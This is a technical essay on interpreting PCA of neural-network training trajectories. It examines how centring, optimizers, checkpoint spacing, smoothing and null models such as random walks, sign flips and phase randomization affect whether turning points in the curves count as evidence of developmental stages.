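Centring a path that consists only of steady drift leaves 100% of the variance in PC1. If x(t) = vt for t from 0 to n, the centred rows are v(t − n/2), which still lie on a straight line. This contradicts Xu's reason for not centring, which is that subtracting the mean removes the drift and spreads it across all the components. Centring does make drift slightly harder to see against noise. In a long random walk with drift, it reduces the drift's contribution to a quarter of its uncentred value and the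 noise's to a third, so the ratio of drift to noise falls by a quarter.

### Does the optimizer create the direction?

Xu attributes the backbone to AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, and writes that replacing AdamW with SGD "eliminates this structure". The comparison covers steps 600 to 2,000, with distances measured from step 600.

| Optimizer | Final validation loss | PC1 share | Components needed for 95% | Distance moved |
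|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.59 | 61.5% | 9 | 113.7 |
| SGD | 8.12 | 100% | 1 | 40.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.10 | 100% | 1 | 54.2 |

By this measure, the SGD runs were more one-dimensional than the AdamW run, and Xu also describes the AdamW path as the multi-dimensional one. This contradicts the idea that AdamW confines training to a line.

The SGD runs also learned little, and weight decay can explain their straight paths. It shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which moves the parameters in a straight line towards zero. If the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice for this kind of model, weight decay at Xu's settings would move them about 40 units with plain SGD and 55 with momentum during this window, even if the model learned nothing. Both figures are very close to the distances in the table. Xu tried to correct for the difference in progress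 by comparing the optimizers at similar losses, and SGD with momentum again had the straighter path. But AdamW passed through that range of losses so quickly that its windows contain only three or four checkpoints.

Another experiment varied β₂, which controls how far back AdamW's running average of squared gradients reaches. With each row scaled to unit length, lowering β₂ from 0.99 to 0.80 reduced PC1's share from 68.8% to 63.8%, and setting it to 0 reduced the share to 52.5%. Without this step, the shares were 83.1%, 79.0% and 81.3%, so much of the trend depends on the scaling. The run with β₂ = 0 also moved more than a thousand times as far as the others and failed the recall task, so it is a poor guide to AdamW's normal behaviour.

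Xu also found that the total movement over 200 steps lined up with PC1, with cosines of about 0.15 to 0.32 early in training, while gradients from single batches hardly did. But PC1 is a weighted sum of those 200-step movements, so some alignment is inevitable. In a random walk of 50 steps, the cosine between step t and PC1 is

√(2/50) · cos(πt/100),

which starts at 0.2. A newly drawn random step, like a gradient from a new batch, would be almost perpendicular to PC1.

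Other measurements distinguish these runs from a random walk. Xu computed PC1 separately for steps 0 to 4,000 and 4,000 to 10,000, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.32 in both training runs. It would be close to zero for two stretches of a random walk in 25 million dimensions. The network's PC1 score also reversed direction at about step 5,100, whereas a random walk's never does.

Xu attributes the path's turn to doubling the weight of the recall task at step 4,000. However, the path had already begun to turn away from its early direction by then, and Xu reports no full-length run without the change. Weight decay, which Xu did not vary under AdamW, could also account for some of the movement back.

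When training was restarted at the final checkpoint with a fresh optimizer and a high weight on the recall task, accuracy on that task rose from 0.16 to 0.78 within 1,000 steps and fell to 0.28 after another 1,000, while the position along PC1 stayed largely unchanged. The second training run showed the same pattern with a lower peak, at most 0.42. A skill can therefore return and disappear with hardly any movement along PC1 on such a plot, even though PC1 holds most of the squared distance.

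### Which checkpoints go into the matrix

PCA weights every checkpoint equally. Saving extra checkpoints early in training therefore gives the early part of the path more influence on the mean and the components, even though the training run is the same.

Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of checkpoint spacing on their 24 regression transformers. Their usual set combined evenly spaced checkpoints, taken every 100 steps, with logarithmically spaced ones. About 30% of the combined set falls in the first tenth of training, compared with about 73% of the logarithmic checkpoints alone and 10% of the evenly spaced ones. The logarithmic set gave curves similar to the combined set's, but the evenly spaced set gave clearly different ones. The researchers suggest that different kinds of variation dominate in that case. However, they also smoothed the evenly spaced curves much less than the other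 two sets, so the difference may not be due to spacing alone.

Uneven spacing also moves the turning points of a random walk, by a calculable amount. The turn in PC2 divides a long, densely sampled walk into two parts that would have the same first eigenvalue if PCA were applied to each separately. With even spacing, these parts are the two halves of the walk. With logarithmic spacing, the early part has more checkpoints but covers less distance.

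For a random walk of 10,000 steps with many logarithmically spaced checkpoints starting at step 1, the curve turns at about step 2,300, after 84% of the checkpoints but only 23% of the steps. PC1 and PC2 hold about 65% and 14% of the variance, compared with 61% and 15% for even spacing, so it is almost impossible to tell from the variance shares that the turn has moved.

The right spacing depends on the purpose. Logarithmic spacing suits the study of fast changes at the start, but it leaves few checkpoints to describe most of the training steps. If the checkpoints are unevenly spaced and each training step should count equally, a researcher can centre the rows with a weighted mean and multiply each row by the square root of the number of steps it represents. A turn that appears both with and without the weights is less likely to come from the saving schedule.

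### Weights, logits, probabilities or losses

PCA also depends on the units of the columns. In parameter space, a layer with weights ten times as large as another's contributes a hundred times as much variance for the same relative change. This difference may not reflect anything about the function the network computes, because in a ReLU network one layer's weights can be scaled up and the next layer's scaled down without changing the output. The choice of parameters also matters. Xu used only the weight matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers, and left out the embeddings and normalization layers.

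Outputs avoid the problem of layer scale but bring choices of their own. A classifier or language model first computes a score called a logit for each class or token. It then converts the logits z into probabilities,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same number to every logit changes the logit vector but not the probabilities. Subtracting each prediction's average logit from its logits removes this movement. Logits can also keep changing long after the prediction has settled. With two classes, raising the difference between their logits from 0 to 5 takes the probability of the higher one from 50% to 99.3%. Raising it from 5 to 10 moves the logits just as far but adds only 0.7 percentage points. A logit plot could therefore show a long final stretch in which the predicted classes stay the same and only their probabilities rise.

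Which changes look large depends on whether they are measured in probability or in loss. In the table below, the probability of the correct token rises by the same amount in both rows.

| Probability of the correct token | Change in probability | Change in its square root | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.068 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 to 0.509 | 0.009 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

In a loss plot, the first row counts about 17,000 times as much as the second after squaring, while in a probability plot the two count equally. Using square roots of the probabilities falls in between. The distance between two rows of these square roots is, up to a constant factor, the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so ordinary PCA on those rows preserves it.

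*Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) used Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances to track how a language model's estimate of a probability distribution changed as the model saw more data in its prompt. These estimates also followed low-dimensional paths. Points along each path correspond to different prompt lengths rather than training steps, so a low-dimensional path through probability space can occur without any change in the weights.

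The choice of inputs determines which changes the curve can show. Carroll and colleagues found that 16 sequences were enough for fairly stable curves, but all of them came from the same task, so other inputs might give different curves. They recorded the prediction after every example in a sequence. Recording only the final prediction would have hidden much of the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor.

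For a language model, the mix of texts in the test set has a similar effect. Including the same text four times quadruples its contribution to the squared distances between checkpoints. If the test set is mostly code, the leading components will probably describe how the model learned code.

### Smoothing and the timing of a turn

Researchers often smooth PC scores before marking the turning points. Carroll and colleagues replaced each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 20 checkpoints. Their checkpoints were unevenly spaced, so that standard deviation spans about 20 training steps at the beginning of the run and about 1,900 at the end. They also published the raw curves beside the smoothed ones, so readers can see what the smoothing changed.

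Smoothing can move a turn as well as make it easier to see. If a score rises at a constant rate, reaches a sharp peak and then falls at one ninth of that rate, a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation σ moves the peak later by 1.28σ, or about 26 checkpoints when σ is 20. Networks often change quickly and then slow down, so delays of this kind are likely. When a turn appears to coincide with another event, the match is therefore precise only to about the width of the kernel.

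Hoogland and colleagues rely more heavily on smoothing because they look for finer geometric features. One is a cusp, where the curve stops and may turn suddenly. Another is a vertex, where the curve briefly behaves as if it were orbiting a fixed point. To find vertices, they draw osculating circles, the circles that fit the curve most closely at each point, and look for places where many neighbouring circles nearly coincide. These circles depend on second derivatives, which are very sensitive to noise, so the method needs a smooth curve. But smoothing pure noise also produces gentle bends, and some of them will have vertices.

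Even without noise, the curve of a random walk has a vertex, because its plot of PC2 against PC1 is a parabola whose vertex falls exactly halfway through the walk. Hoogland and colleagues set a stricter condition for what they call a "form", requiring a cusp or vertex at the same time in every pair of the components they use. The ideal random walk fails this condition at the halfway point, because its plot of PC3 against PC1 has an inflection there instead. Meeting the condition is therefore more informative than a single bend, provided the features stay in place when the smoothing width changes.

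### Random projections and nonlinear maps

For very large networks, the matrix of checkpoints can be too large to handle easily. Storing 1,500 checkpoints of a network with 25 million parameters takes about 150 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The random projection that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used for ResNet-50 cuts this to 180 megabytes. The typical relative error in a squared distance is √(2/k) for a projection to k dimensions. This error was negligible with their 30,000 dimensions, but with 200 it would be 10% and would affect components with small variance most. All the checkpoints must use the same projection, because a new one for each checkpoint would destroy the distances between them.

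A random projection changes the curve much less than a nonlinear embedding such as UMAP or PHATE. UMAP connects each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a flat layout that keeps those neighbours close. PHATE computes distances from the probabilities of short random walks between neighbouring points, then draws a map that fits those distances. Both can reveal branches or curved surfaces that would overlap in a flat PCA plot. But their axes have no fixed meaning in the original space, they don't show how much variance each axis explains, and their layouts depend on settings such as the number of neighbours.

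Methods that work from nearest neighbours don't avoid the random-walk problem either. In a high-dimensional random walk, as on a straight line, a checkpoint's nearest neighbours are the ones just before and after it, so these methods tend to draw either one as a continuous strand. If the researcher saved no checkpoints for part of the run, the strand may break into separate clusters, which a reader could mistake for stages. Joining the checkpoints in order and marking their step numbers makes such gaps visible.

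### What to publish with the curve

The most useful addition would be a table of the distances between checkpoints, with each checkpoint's step number. For Xu's 51 checkpoints, the table would hold only 1,275 distances. A reader could then repeat the PCA with or without centring, drop some checkpoints or weight them differently, all without needing the network. For runs with thousands of checkpoints, a well-chosen subset would be enough.

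The same table gives a null model with matching checkpoints and step sizes. To build it, add up the squared distances between consecutive checkpoints and use each running total in place of the measured squared distance:

D²(i, j) = d²(i, i+1) + d²(i+1, i+2) + … + d²(j−1, j).

The null model is a path that moves as far as the real one between checkpoints but always in a new perpendicular direction. Running the same PCA on the distances between its checkpoints shows where its turns would fall. The model leaves out drift, momentum that lasts from one checkpoint to the next, and any pull towards a minimum, so a difference between it and the real path is not by itself evidence of a training stage.

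A reader also needs some details that the distances don't contain:

- which parameters or outputs went into the rows, and in what form (logits, probabilities or losses)
- which inputs the researchers used, and whether a second sample gave the same curve
- the width of any smoothing in training steps, with the raw scores shown alongside
- the settings and random seeds of any projection or nonlinear embedding.

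A paper that claims a component describes a lasting direction of training should also test that component on later checkpoints, as Moore and Ahmed did for random walks. The test needs no extra training, and PC1 should remain dominant if the drift is real and continuing.

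## When a turning point is evidence of a stage

Reading a bend in a PCA curve as the boundary of a stage involves a short argument:

1. PC2 turns at a certain time in training.
2. A process without stages would probably not turn at that time.
3. So a stage ended then.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, because the plot shows that PC2 turns but not what a process without stages would have done.

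To put this in terms of odds, suppose that a researcher starts out thinking stages are as likely as not. The turn should multiply those odds by the probability of seeing it with stages, divided by the probability of seeing it without them. If PC1 rises throughout, PC2 has to turn in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the turn alone changes nothing. The time of the turn can still help. If 90% of runs with stages and 50% of runs without them would turn in the same tenth of training, the odds rise only to 1.8 to 1. If just 5% of runs without stages would turn there, they rise to 18 to 1. (These percentages are invented.)

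Many processes without stages also produce turning points, including random walks with or without drift, and even processes without noise. Suppose that training has to remove a fast error and a slow error, both equal to 1 at the start, and that every step removes 1% of the remaining fast error and 0.1% of the remaining slow error. Over 3,000 steps, PC1 holds 89% of the variance and PC2 holds 11%, and PC2 turns at about step 370, when the fast error is down to about 2%. The same rule applies before and after that step, though some people would still call this two stages.

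### Three resting places

Now suppose a network does have stages. Its parameters stay at a point A, jump to B, stay there, and then jump to C. The two jumps are perpendicular and equally long, and the network spends the same number of checkpoints at each of the three points.

| | Position | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.47 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.71 | −0.24 |

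PC1 accounts for 75% of the variance and PC2 for 25%, and the PC2 score reverses direction at B. A high-dimensional random walk with three checkpoints gives the same scores and shares, because it also consists of two equal, perpendicular steps. The two trajectories therefore look the same in a plot of PC2 against PC1.

Plotting the scores against time does tell them apart if there are many checkpoints. The resting network's scores stay flat at three levels with abrupt jumps in between, whereas the scores of a long random walk trace cosines. A researcher who keeps only one checkpoint from each supposed stage can't see this difference. The other way to tell them apart is to train again from a new random seed. If B is a real stage, the network should pass through it again, but a new random walk would go somewhere else.

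In this example, PC2 is at its highest for the whole time the network spends at B, so the turning point coincides with the whole stage, not just its end. The stage begins and ends with the jumps on either side. With four resting places at the corners of the earlier cube path, PC2 is equally high at the second and third, so the turn includes the boundary between them. In the earlier example of one smooth change that reaches some outputs sooner than others, the turn falls in the middle of the change. Even when a turn has a real cause, other evidence is therefore needed to tell what happened at that time.

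The turn at B does not depend on how long the network rests at each point. Suppose A receives 80% of the checkpoints and B and C receive 10% each. The shares become 85% and 15%, but PC2 still turns at B, which now lies between 80% and 90% of the way through training. To see why, write w for the fraction of checkpoints at each point. The covariance between the two coordinates is

w_C − (w_B + w_C) w_C = w_A w_C,

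which is always positive. PC1 therefore has a positive component along both jumps and rises at each of them. PC2 is perpendicular to PC1, so it must rise at one jump and fall at the other.

### PC1 as a developmental clock

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the studies by Hoogland and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues, responded to scepticism about these curves in the comments on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard*. He agrees that published papers have misread Lissajous curves, but he thinks their turning points can still be meaningful. He suggests that if training has stages, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock". PC2 would then reach its turning point near the middle of development, even when this is far from the middle of elapsed time. He also conjectures that later components help locate stages by dividing development further, like a binary tree. Murfet says he got some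 way towards a proof but had to move on, and he advises treating the idea with caution.

Carroll and colleagues interpret PC1 similarly. They say the largest component of a time series typically reflects the development time of the underlying process, including periods of stasis and rapid change.

The three resting places partly support the conjecture. With equal times, B lies halfway along PC1's range. When A takes up 80% of the checkpoints, B moves to 60% of the range, and even when A takes up 98%, B only reaches 62%. The long wait at A does seem to have little effect on B's position along PC1. However, this result depends on the two jumps being about equally long, so "the middle of development" means little more than the middle of the distance travelled. If the jump from B to C is three times as long as the jump from A to B, and the times are equal, PC2 still turns at B, but B lies only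 6% of the way along PC1.

A binary tree doesn't quite fit the ideal curves either. The turns in PC2 and PC4 divide a long random walk into halves and quarters, but those in PC3 divide it into thirds.

A more serious difficulty is that PC1 also advances with time in processes that don't develop. In the earlier random walk of 1,000 steps, whose noise variance halves every 100 steps, PC2 turns at about step 200. By then the walk is 59% of the way along PC1, after only 20% of the time. The network that rests at A for most of training behaves in almost the same way.

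Murfet's conjecture is still a useful reply to anyone who dismisses a turn just because it looks like part of a Lissajous curve, since PCA can also produce such a curve from real stages. But the conjecture assumes that there are stages and concerns where PCA would place them, so it can't help establish that they exist.

### Cosine content

For a protein simulation of length T, GROMACS defines the cosine content of component i, with scores p(t), as

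(2/T) · (∫ cos(iπt/T) p(t) dt)² / ∫ p(t)² dt.

The cosine content is 1 if the scores follow the cosine that diffusion would produce, and 0 if they are uncorrelated with it. Experts differ on what a high value means. According to the GROMACS manual, values close to 1 in the first few components mean that the largest fluctuations come from random diffusion and are unrelated to the forces on the atoms. Schultze (2021) also considers a trajectory less informative the more it resembles a cosine. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry, a high value means the simulation has not yet converged, but the direction of the component may still be meaningful.

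Wassenaar (2015), in *Cosine content of an eigenvector in PCA after 100ns still 0.9*, goes further, saying that a high cosine content only indicates net movement in one direction during the simulation. The protein might really be changing shape, in a simulation too short to show the change reversing.

Applying the formula to paths with known stages supports Wassenaar.

| Path | Cosine content of PC1 | Cosine content of PC2 |
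|---|---|---|
| Long random walk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steady movement in one direction, then equally far in a perpendicular one | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Equal rests at A, B and C | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The second path has two stages with a sharp corner between them, yet the test barely distinguishes it from noise. Even a path with a single abrupt jump halfway through has a cosine content of 0.81 for PC1, so high cosine content doesn't rule out a stage. PC1 of a neural network's training path will almost always have high cosine content, because training usually moves the parameters well away from their random starting point and doesn't bring them back.

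A low value is evidence against a plain random walk with equal steps. But shrinking steps and unevenly spaced checkpoints also distort the cosines, so we can't take a low value as evidence of stages.

Both GROMACS and the Max Planck Institute recommend comparing the components from different parts of a run. GROMACS does this with an overlap measure. If A and B now stand for the covariance matrices of the first and second halves, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the overlap is

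s(A, B) = 1 − √( tr((A^½ − B^½)²) / (tr A + tr B) ).

The score is 1 when the matrices are identical and 0 when the two halves move in perpendicular subspaces. It is a good test of whether a direction lasts, but a poor test of stages. Constant drift without noise scores 1 even though it has no stages. The path with a corner scores 0 because each stage moves in its own direction, and a high-dimensional random walk also scores close to 0.

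### Why a permutation test fails

Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, Corlouer, proposed a permutation test. One shuffles the data to break up its correlations, applies PCA to many shuffled copies, and checks whether the real eigenvalues are unusually large by comparison. Corlouer worried that this might take too much computation, but the bigger problem is that neither of the obvious ways to shuffle a trajectory tests for a random walk.

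One way to shuffle the data is to reorder whole checkpoints. PCA does not depend on the order of the rows, so this leaves every component, variance share and score unchanged and alters only the lines joining the points. Every shuffled copy has the same eigenvalues as the original, so the test can never reject the null hypothesis.

The other way is to shuffle each coordinate separately. *PCAtest*, a paper on software for testing the significance of PCA, explains that this keeps each variable's values but breaks the correlations between variables. It therefore tests the hypothesis that the variables are uncorrelated. It also destroys a trajectory's smoothness, because neighbouring checkpoints no longer resemble each other. With 21 checkpoints in a very high-dimensional space, each of the 20 possible components of a shuffled copy holds about 5% of the variance. PC1 of an ordinary random walk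 holds 61%, so the walk would appear highly structured every time under this test.

Researchers use similar shuffles on neural recordings. *Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace*, a study of monkeys, shuffled the neurons at each time, the times within each neuron, and both together. It ran each shuffle 1,000 times and judged significance against the 95th percentile of the variance shares from the shuffled data. Such a test can show that the recordings contain some structure, but that structure may be only smoothness over time, which random walks also have.

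### Null models that keep the motion

A better null model keeps what a process without stages could share with training, and randomizes only what would be special about a stage. The table of distances between checkpoints already provides a random walk with matching step sizes, and it takes little more to add drift. Let ℓₖ be the distance between checkpoints k and k + 1, and R the distance from the first checkpoint to the last. Suppose that a fraction f of the length of every step points in one fixed direction, and that the rest of the step is perpendicular to everything before it. Then

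f² = (R² − Σℓₖ²) / ((Σℓₖ)² − Σℓₖ²),

and the squared distance between checkpoints i and j in the null model is

D²(i, j) = (1 − f²) Σℓₖ² + f² (Σℓₖ)²,

with both sums running over the steps from i to j. If R² is smaller than Σℓₖ², there is no such drift and f is zero. PCA of these distances shows where PC2 would turn, and how much variance it would hold, in a process with the same step sizes and overall displacement.

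For the path with a corner, which has 1,000 steps of length 1, this null model of straight drift with noise also turns at half time. But PC2 would hold only about 0.03% of the variance in the null model, compared with 20% in the real path. Comparing only the times of the turns would therefore miss strong evidence against the null model.

The example of A, B and C shows a limit of matching step sizes. If the null model has two equal jumps at the same times, its distances are identical to the real ones, so the test finds nothing unusual. The evidence for stages in that case is the network's two bursts of movement, which the null model reproduces. A plot of the distance between consecutive checkpoints would show both bursts without PCA, although a sudden change in the learning rate can also cause a burst.

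A related test multiplies each recorded update, the change from one checkpoint to the next, by +1 or −1 at random and adds the results up into a new path. Each update keeps its length and, apart from its sign, its direction, so the test allows for noise that is larger in some directions than in others. Subtracting the average update before the flips and adding it back afterward preserves drift as well.

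On the path with a corner, the flipped versions with drift are typically about 11 step lengths from the straight line between their ends at the halfway point, while the real corner is 354 step lengths away. On the jumps from A to B to C, plain sign flips leave all three distances unchanged, so they detect nothing. Sign flips also destroy momentum, which alone could make a smooth path fail the test when checkpoints are frequent. It is therefore safer to flip runs of consecutive updates together, with each run longer than the optimizer's memory.

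Phase randomization preserves momentum more directly. *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* used it on brain recordings. The method splits each time series into waves with a Fourier transform, shifts the waves by random amounts, and adds them together again. This preserves the autocorrelation of each series, meaning how each value depends on earlier ones. Using the same random shifts for every series also preserves the covariance between them.

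For a training run, phase randomization should be applied to the updates instead of the positions. A Fourier transform treats the end of a series as if it joined the beginning, so randomizing the positions would compare training with a path that ends near where it began. Randomizing the updates preserves their average, and therefore the total displacement, along with momentum and the covariance between parameters. It removes the timing of changes. It also spreads any decrease in step size across the whole run, so if the steps shrink, the updates need to be rescaled beforehand and scaled back afterwards. One can then count how often the randomized paths turn as close to an independently chosen event as the real path does. For an ideal random walk, every randomized copy still turns halfway through, so a turn that coincides with an event at that point would not be evidence of a stage.

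None of these models covers the fast and slow errors, whose path bends consistently without noise or stages. Rejecting a random walk with drift is evidence that the path bends more than such a walk would, but it does not settle whether the bend is a stage.

### Repeated seeds and control runs

A turn that recurs at the same time in every training run is weak evidence of a stage, because random walks with the same step sizes also turn at the same time as each other. Their turns happen in different places, however. Two walks of 1,000 steps from a common starting point are about 32 step lengths apart at half time, although each is only about 22 from the start. If networks trained with different seeds pass through the same intermediate solution, they should be closer together at the turn than the random walks are.

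The comparison has to use outputs instead of parameters. A shared drift could also bring the runs together, but it would keep them near the straight line from start to end. To distinguish a drift from a detour through B, one can measure the vector from the midpoint of each run's own line to the run's position at the turn, then average these vectors over the seeds. Averaging preserves a detour that the runs share but shrinks random displacements. For random walks of 1,000 steps, the displacement is about 16 step lengths in one run and about 4 in the average of 16 runs.

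Carroll and colleagues used joint trajectory PCA to compare training on different data, but they point out that it also works for different seeds of the same training run. If the same bend appears across seeds, it isn't an accident of one run. It could still come from a smooth path that every network follows without stages, because the fast and slow errors would trace the same bend every time.

A control run without learning can reveal other causes of a turning point. For a classifier, one could keep the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule but redraw the labels at random at every step, so that the network can learn nothing useful about individual images. (Fixed random labels would not work, because a network can memorize them.) If PC2 turns at the same time in this run, learning is not needed to explain the turn in the real run. If it turns at a different time, the result is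 harder to interpret, because gradients shrink as a network learns and may not shrink in the control.

A weaker network that does learn, such as the one-layer language model that Olsson and colleagues used, is often a more informative control. It needs its own PCA as well as a projection onto the shared axes, because a turn can appear in one but not the other.

### Independent measures and interventions

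An independent measure, such as the loss on new tasks in the study by Carroll and colleagues, is stronger evidence of a stage if the researcher chose it before seeing the curve. Suppose that, in a run without stages, each measure has a 10% chance of changing noticeably near the turn. A match with one measure chosen beforehand would then be fairly surprising. But if the researcher tries 20 measures that are independent of one another after seeing the curve, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

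It helps to choose the measure, the window size and any smoothing before computing the PCA. It should also be possible for the measure not to match the curve. The average loss on the examples in the matrix is a poor choice because it is computed from the same numbers as the curve. The loss on other inputs is better, and a direct test for a mechanism, such as the strength of induction heads, is better still. Comparing the match with matches in phase-randomized or step-matched paths accounts for the fast changes early in training.

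Interventions provide the strongest evidence because they let the researcher predict how the turn should change. If a turn marks the start of memorization, delaying memorization should delay the turn, and preventing memorization should remove the turn. Varying the task lists of the regression networks and smearing the keys of the language models were interventions of this kind.

An intervention can also move a turn just by changing the pace of training. A lower learning rate would delay the turn in most runs, whether or not training has stages. To check for this, one can compute the step-matched null model separately for each run. Suppose the intervention moves the turn from step 3,000 to step 15,000. If the null model's turn moves just as far, the change in step sizes is enough to explain the shift. If the null model's turn hardly moves, pace is a poor explanation, and the intervention has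 probably changed the path that training takes.
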